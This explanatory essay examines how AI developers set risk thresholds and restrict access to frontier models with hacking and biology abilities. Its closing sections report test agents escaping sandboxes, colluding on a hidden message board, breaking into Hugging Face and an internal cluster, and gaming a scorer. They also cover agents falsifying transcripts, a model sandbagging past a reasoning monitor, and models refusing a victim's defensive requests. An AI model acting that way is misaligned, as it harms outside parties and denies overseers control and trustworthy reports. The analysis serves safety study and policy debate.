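Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the weights. The company had not established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related practice tasks. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The tests included trials of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, virology problems, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

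Anthropic released the model before it had finished evaluating it, and said it might go back to the older protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* argues that starting early gave the company time to refine the new measures before it needed them. This seems sensible, since a company that waited for proof that the measures were needed would have to delay the model or sell it with weaker protections in the meantime.

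The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It focused on universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past a model's protections, because making a weapon requires help with many steps over a long time, and a single answer would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. They found a few that might have worked, which the company said it could fix.

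OpenAI used similar reasoning two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that the model appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that the extra safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label.

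More than a year later, OpenAI still described the label as precautionary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests for High. On one set of virology problems, it scored 56%, while the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. But OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

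Anthropic now uses two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, says Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 because it could give specific, practical information useful even to experts. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

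For CB-2, Anthropic still argues that its model lacks the capability, concluding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that this finding depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

The definition of CB-2 has also changed. It used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it now describes a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards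 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged it to be below CB-2. The older wording might have required a different conclusion.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Most of the tests behind these labels take place on a computer, although a threshold is supposed to indicate real danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in an actual laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction beyond safety and AI training.

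The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results reflect what the models could do, not how well the developers' filters worked.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

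So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. On the central tasks, AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A 40% increase could matter if many people tried to make a weapon, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the models' scores on written tests.

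The trial is good evidence that when Anthropic and OpenAI applied their first biology labels, a typical beginner using AI was still unlikely to manage this kind of laboratory work in two months. It doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because Anthropic's threshold at the time assumed an attacker with money and up to a year, and neither company claimed to have established that its models had reached its threshold. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about Astra or Mythos 5.1.

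### Hacking

OpenAI approached its High threshold for hacking through a series of coding models. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold. In *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, it argued that the next model was also below High. By February 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, so it activated the corresponding safeguards even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model had done so.

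Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming from the start. OpenAI held back full developer access and restricted the model's use for high-risk security work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, largely because of its hacking ability. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. *RSP Evaluations* notes that this conclusion relied on judgement because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's tests.

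### The tests behind Astra's Critical label

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra's hacking ability as Critical on 1 September 2026, having earlier said it could not rule out that level. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

OpenAI combined automated tests with longer attacks that its own experts supervised. Irregular, a security company, ran further tests. The table compares some of Astra's results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

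| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks, succeeding at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

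Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. But it may have memorized some of the answers from its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

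In the supervised attacks, Astra had to break into widely used, well-defended software on its own. The experts could stop it for safety reasons but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, it had an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of an operating system in less than 12 hours.

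Irregular reported less success. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have used different standards for a hardened target. The results clearly show a large improvement over Sol, but two supervised successes are weak evidence that Astra can break into "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the stricter label, which errs on the side of caution.

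The company then argued that its safeguards made Astra safe to release. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that sought help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

### Automated AI research

Throughout this period, OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that their models are not capable of automating AI research. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex below High for AI self-improvement, although the company had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster 'Agentic' Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers.

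Astra also fell below High. It solved 78% of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days. OpenAI also tested how well Astra could write efficient code for its chips, train small models and improve existing ones. The company cautioned that success with a small model doesn't demonstrate the ability to run training at the frontier.

These claims that a model can't do something depend on catching any sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous topics and to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught Sol nearly every time. On a programming test, it never caught Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. These tests provide no evidence that Astra underperforms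 on purpose without being told to, but the result weakens every claim about what it cannot do, including OpenAI's finding that it is below Critical in biology.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

To take unauthorised action, an agent needs both the skill to get round a restriction and the tendency to try. OpenAI measured this tendency in GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's first users received it at the end of June 2026. Following the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company built a test in which a model faces very hard hacking tasks and can cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. OpenAI says this result describes the model without its usual safeguards, which it believes would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

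Astra never tried to cheat in this test. To support its release, OpenAI argued that the model was more trustworthy and that monitors could stop it if it misbehaved. The monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation, but they run alongside the agent, so harm can occur before they react. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures doesn't make the model reliable in every setting. OpenAI had applied a special check to Astra that did not exist when Sol was released.

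### Do useful skills bring dangerous ones with them?

On this explanation, companies train models for profitable work, such as programming, and dangerous abilities arrive as a side effect. This fits hacking fairly well. OpenAI's models approached and then reached the High level for cybersecurity over a series of coding products, and OpenAI reported in its August announcement that Astra had advanced in coding and cybersecurity together.

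A model that programmed as well as its peers but was much worse at hacking would be evidence against the explanation that hacking ability comes with programming ability. Opus 5 partly fits this description. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model sometimes matches or beats Anthropic's strongest models on general evaluations but is weaker at hacking and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. The explanation also seems incomplete for GPT-5.3-Codex. Pulse 2.0 reports that it was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to find software flaws, so its hacking ability was partly deliberate.

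General progress doesn't raise every dangerous ability equally. Astra solved about two and a half times as many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on a test of designing virus shells for gene therapy (0.528 for Astra and 0.529 for Sol) and on predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses could enter.

Biology got the first label, probably because the biology thresholds required only that a model could help beginners, and models can learn a lot of biology from text. If programming were the main source of danger, hacking might have been expected to come first. The side-effect explanation therefore accounts for the rise of hacking ability better than for the order of the labels.

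### Do companies skip checks on capabilities outside their policies?

Persuasion is a good test of this explanation. OpenAI tracked it as a risk category in its first Preparedness Framework but removed it in April 2025. Astra's system card assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement against the framework but has no section on persuasion.

By then, models on the market were already more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes. The models included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

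AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. After two days of coaching with the same AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than people who had a neutral conversation, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more.

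AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people can ignore a chatbot that tries to change their politics.

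Persuasion fits the explanation, since it reached the public after OpenAI stopped tracking it and without a special argument for its release. But it fits equally well with the idea that useful skills bring dangerous ones, because any chatbot that can explain quickly can also argue quickly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which factual detail mattered more to persuasion than a model's size or its ability to tailor messages to a person. OpenAI may also have had a principled reason to leave persuasion out of its framework, which covers only catastrophic harm. It is hard to connect such harm to an effect that mostly fades within a year.

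Missing thresholds are a weak explanation for the order of releases, because developers have limited releases without them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of an ability its policy didn't cover, and OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, four years before it had a framework. The missing thresholds are still a real gap in the rules, since a company may act without one if the danger seems serious enough, but nothing in its policy requires it to.

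### Do companies release what they can filter?

The remaining explanation is that a capability reaches the public sooner when a developer can block its harmful uses without also blocking many customers' legitimate requests. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help with biological weapons, so Anthropic could aim its classifiers at a narrow range of requests and release Opus 4 to the public. Hacking is harder to filter because people who defend computer systems need many of the same techniques as attackers, so developers limited who could use the strongest hacking capabilities.

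In two cases in 2026, better safeguards made wider access possible while the underlying ability remained. Two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it put Fable 5 on general release with classifiers that detect hacking. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model less than four weeks after its first warning.

Persuasion counts against this explanation because developers released it widely without a good way to block its harmful uses. A filter could not easily distinguish manipulation from ordinary argument, and even the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Opus 4 is a smaller exception because its classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. For those,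 Anthropic relied on other protections, such as training the model to refuse. Filters seem to determine what form of access a developer offers once it has decided that a capability needs guarding.

The reasoning could also become circular if a filter counts as workable just because a company released the model. Independent tests help to avoid this. SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, while Astra refused 83% and still answered 95% of harmless requests. Some of the answers the models gave to requests on SecureBio's list may have been fairly harmless, but OpenAI released Sol while about a third of those requests could still get an answer.

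## Does releasing a model to defenders first reduce harm?

A restricted release keeps a model away from most attackers for a while. If its first users maintain widely used software, they can use that time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic built Project Glasswing, its access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, around this idea. The delay helps the public only if the fixes reach people's computers before attackers get a similar model.

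### The restricted releases of 2026

| Model | First outside users | What everyone else had to do without | When access widened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, from early April | The whole model | To about 150 more organisations on 2 June |
| Mythos 5 and its successors, from June | Approved Glasswing customers and vetted defenders | The version with looser safeguards; anyone can use its twin, Fable | Still restricted |
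| GPT-6 Astra, from September | "Alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure | The most advanced hacking abilities | When OpenAI is satisfied with the safeguards; no date set |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from the end of September | A limited group | Unclear | Unclear |

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expanded the project in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and the new members included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more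 than 100 million people.

Later in June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release, with classifiers that detect hacking. It has since offered its strongest models in pairs, turning the defenders' temporary head start into a lasting difference between two groups of customers. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but customers have to apply for Mythos 5.1 and pass a check, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

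OpenAI released Astra to the public in September without its most advanced hacking abilities, which it reserved from the start for alpha testers. The testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI plans to admit more users through its Daybreak Blue programme once it is confident that Astra helps defenders without helping attackers too much.

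Less is known about Google's approach. According to Freedom Bunker, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so any head start for Argon's first users was probably short.

### What did Anthropic give up?

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X on 21 October. He said the company first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He added that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

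Anthropic's announcements from the time confirm that only selected partners could use Mythos Preview from April, and that general release came in June. The February date and the size of the sacrifice come only from the company. The sacrifice is plausible, since Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But there may have been other reasons for the delay. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether Anthropic was using talk of danger to hide that it lacked the computing power to serve the model to the public.

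Even if Amodei's account is accurate, defenders outside Anthropic had the model for about two months before general release, not four. The utilities and healthcare providers that joined on 2 June had it for less than a month. Fable 5's classifiers extended the defenders' advantage by limiting ordinary users' ability to hack with the model after release.

### A race to patch each flaw

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long such a head start should be. The game is played by a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window, W, the number of weeks the defender has the new model before the attacker gets it. If W is zero, both get it at the same time. The developer can also withhold the model from both, which the paper calls an embargo.

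The defender and attacker then race over each software flaw. Each can attempt one step a week.

- The defender finds the flaw, writes a patch, tests it and ships it. Users then install the patch gradually, and it takes nine weeks to reach all of them.
- The attacker finds the flaw, writes an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and uses it. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also work backwards from the patch to the flaw.

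Every step except shipping can fail, with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. Each week, an attacker with a working exploit does damage in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues solve the race from the last week backwards, assuming both sides always choose their best move. The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus c × W, where W is the number of weeks the developer holds the model back and c is its loss per week from doing so.

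Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same calculation to three cases, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model.

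| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the patch comes out first. The attacker can still do some damage afterwards by working backwards from the patch. This takes about six weeks on average with Opus 4.6, and by then around a third of users still haven't installed the patch.

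The full model gives similar results. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed. When the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6 and only the defender had Mythos Preview, the frequency was 0.26 and the defender was clearly better off. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in ability between the two sides matters more than their shared level. An embargo wouldn't create such a gap, because it would leave both sides with the older model.

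Landolt and colleagues found that the best head start for defenders with Mythos Preview was 12 weeks when there was one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there were two. They also varied their estimates of the models' abilities at random, 150 times for each of four successive upgrades. A temporary head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these trials.

### How far to trust the 168 days

The weekly probabilities are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them by having GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each "expert" used test results and system cards to estimate each model's chance of completing each step. Because all five were the same model, they may well share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

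The cost of delay is even less certain because there are no public data on it. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and picked one at which a temporary window made sense. A company that lost more from each week of delay would choose a shorter window, and the model can't be used to determine which cost is realistic. Landolt and colleagues present the 168 days as approximate because they converted the model's turns into calendar time using average repair times across the software industry.

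Landolt and colleagues also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. This overstates the defender's strength, but they argue that it doesn't change which release policy is best.

A more serious problem is that a head start cannot hurt the defender in this model. The attacker has to use the older AI model until the head start ends, nobody leaks the new one, and no other developer releases an equivalent. There is also only one defender, so nobody responsible for protecting a system is left without access. Early access is therefore bound to help, and the developer only has to decide how much delay it can accept. The model is more useful for explaining why simultaneous release helps attackers and for showing which steps matter. The defender's speed at writing and testing patches affected the results most, which suggests that an AI model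 that finds flaws faster will help much less if people cannot keep up with the repairs.

### Firefox and the patching backlog

Firefox is the best example of the approach working. Landolt and colleagues report that its developer, Mozilla, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. An attacker who later got a similar model could not use those flaws against anyone with an up-to-date browser. Nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found, so fixing them may have prevented many attacks or none.

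Mozilla controls its own code and can repair it itself. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects with few staff, where patching was far slower. According to Anthropic's dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quotes, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, about seven weeks into the programme, and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%). An article on longform.social reports that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 vulnerabilities Anthropic rated high or critical (14%), and that some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

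The reported flaws were a small part of the backlog. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic said the model found them faster than people could check, report and repair them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. In the May status report he was commenting on, Anthropic had said that publishing details before users have updated would put them at risk. It promised to say more once patches were widespread. Such delays are normal in computer security, but they mean outsiders cannot yet check most of the findings.

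Some of the findings may not be real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a batch that included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability, and notes that Claude rated the severity of the flaws it had found. The 6% figure may therefore make the programme look worse than it was, because false positives don't need patches. The count was also taken early. In Landolt and colleagues' model, a defender with Mythos Preview takes ten weeks on average to ship a patch, so most patches would have been unfinished after seven weeks. But Fable 5 was generally released within six weeks of the count, and the maintainers were unlikely to have cleared the backlog by then.

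Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. The evidence is thin, since the report is a single sentence, and it doesn't mention any subsequent attack. If the report is correct, at least one outside group did not have to wait for access. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of partners, so a programme that admits more defenders has to accept more of that risk or vet them more carefully.

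### How long can a head start last?

A developer can delay the public release of its own model, but defenders lose their head start once attackers can download an equally capable one. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices and took 20 minutes of human attention.

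*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. The US government's testers at CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That supports part of the paper's case but doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

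GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about six months after Anthropic says it first had such a model. Both gaps fit the common estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. This lag limits how long a head start defenders can get, and a developer uses up part of it while it keeps a model to itself. Anthropic had its model for about two months before it announced the partners' access. It may have needed that time for testing, but meanwhile competitors could catch up and outside defenders could not use the model to patch anything.

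Landolt and colleagues' window of 168 days, counted from early April, would have lasted until late September. GLM-5.3 cut it short by about a month, which left barely enough time to repair even one flaw. By their figures, the defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch and users need nine more to install it, a total of 19 weeks, or more than four months. An organisation that handles its most dangerous flaws first could still prevent a lot of harm in that time, but it could not work through a backlog of thousands.

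The race between attackers and defenders also restarts with each stronger model. By the time GLM-5.3 gave attackers roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview, approved defenders had newer versions of Mythos, and some soon had Astra. If developers keep giving defenders their latest models first, defenders could stay several months ahead indefinitely. But they would need to patch at the pace of AI releases, and open-source maintainers were already struggling to patch the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found.

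### Who counts as a defender?

Selected access lets a private company decide who can protect themselves first. Big Technology raises the question of who benefits most when a few companies that already dominate the industry have the most capable models. Glasswing's launch partners include several of the world's most valuable companies, which compete with firms that did not get the model. *Claude Mythos*, published on thezvi, supports the restriction but raises a related question about who would decide to widen access. Anthropic planned to see how Glasswing went and then decide when "we" could do so, but it was unclear whether "we" meant the company, its partners or the government.

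The case for giving large companies early access is strong. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs its software, everyone who uses that software benefits. A small business gains more from a safer operating system than from access to a hacking model it has no staff to use. Thezvi also argues that giving Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have let attackers find unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software.

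This argument is weaker for organisations that have to respond to attacks on their own systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack. The models refused, Forlini reports, and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios. The safeguards on the general version can also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

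Developers also have a financial interest in who gets access. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company could therefore favour its best customers and describe them as the most important defenders. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has done this while its list of alpha testers is secret. Published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and a right of appeal would reduce this problem without opening the model to everyone. Emergency access for organisations under attack would have helped Hugging Face.

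### Would it work for biology?

In June Amodei wrote that serious biological risks from AI may soon follow those in cybersecurity. A developer might respond by giving its strongest biology model to vaccine and drug researchers several months before releasing it to anyone else.

Biological defence takes much longer than patching software, where a company can send one patch to every user at almost no cost. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* estimates that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. A six-month head start covers about a fifteenth of that. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines, but manufacturers still have to produce the doses and people have to agree to take them.

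A defender against biological attacks would also know less about which threat to prepare for. A software patch removes a particular flaw that an attacker might otherwise use, while a vaccine protects against one disease or a few related ones, and an attacker who knows about it can choose another.

In the terms of Landolt and colleagues' model, protection would reach people so slowly that the defender could do little before attackers also gained access. Early access would then do little more than an embargo, which also keeps the model from attackers. It could still help with quicker measures, such as better screening of DNA orders or tests that detect an outbreak sooner. For most biological threats, though, a developer would have to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers for years, and it cannot do that alone if open-weight models catch up within months.

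## What risks arise before a model is released?

A model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it, and choosing its first users carefully does not prevent that. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check at public release would never have covered it.

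Even a model that a developer plans to release poses risks beforehand. During training, it may break out of its test environment to earn a higher score. Testers switch off some of its safeguards, and staff may then connect it to company systems that customers never see.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent (a copy of a model working by itself with software tools) has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran without many of the safeguards on its public models. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software that could reach the internet.

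Some of the tasks were impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages in the shared service, and other agents replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

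Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they concluded from a published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. METR's and OpenAI's explanations of the attack on Hugging Face both involve the agents trying to cheat on the test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online.

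The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them along with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model some outside users already had access to, played a smaller part. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

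Some agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical". METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even this much tampering is a serious problem for evaluators, because they rely on transcripts.

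### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed both, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages |
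| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during a hacking test | Responders traced a security alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning during these tests |
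| 19–20 July | Took control of a research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's clearest chance to prevent the break-in came on 27 June, two weeks before it happened. By then, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

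The warnings in May also mattered because the models were still in training. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. In at least one case, an agent earned a reward for copying a hidden answer, which reinforced the behaviour. If OpenAI had stopped the training in May, it could have corrected the model as well as the systems around it.

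Rebuilding those systems did not remove every trace of the agents. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Testing the second model in a clean environment would not have revealed this risk.

OpenAI is the only source for much of this history. METR and Redwood Research did not examine the incidents during training or OpenAI's response to them. METR also admits that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it was aware that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to those conclusions.

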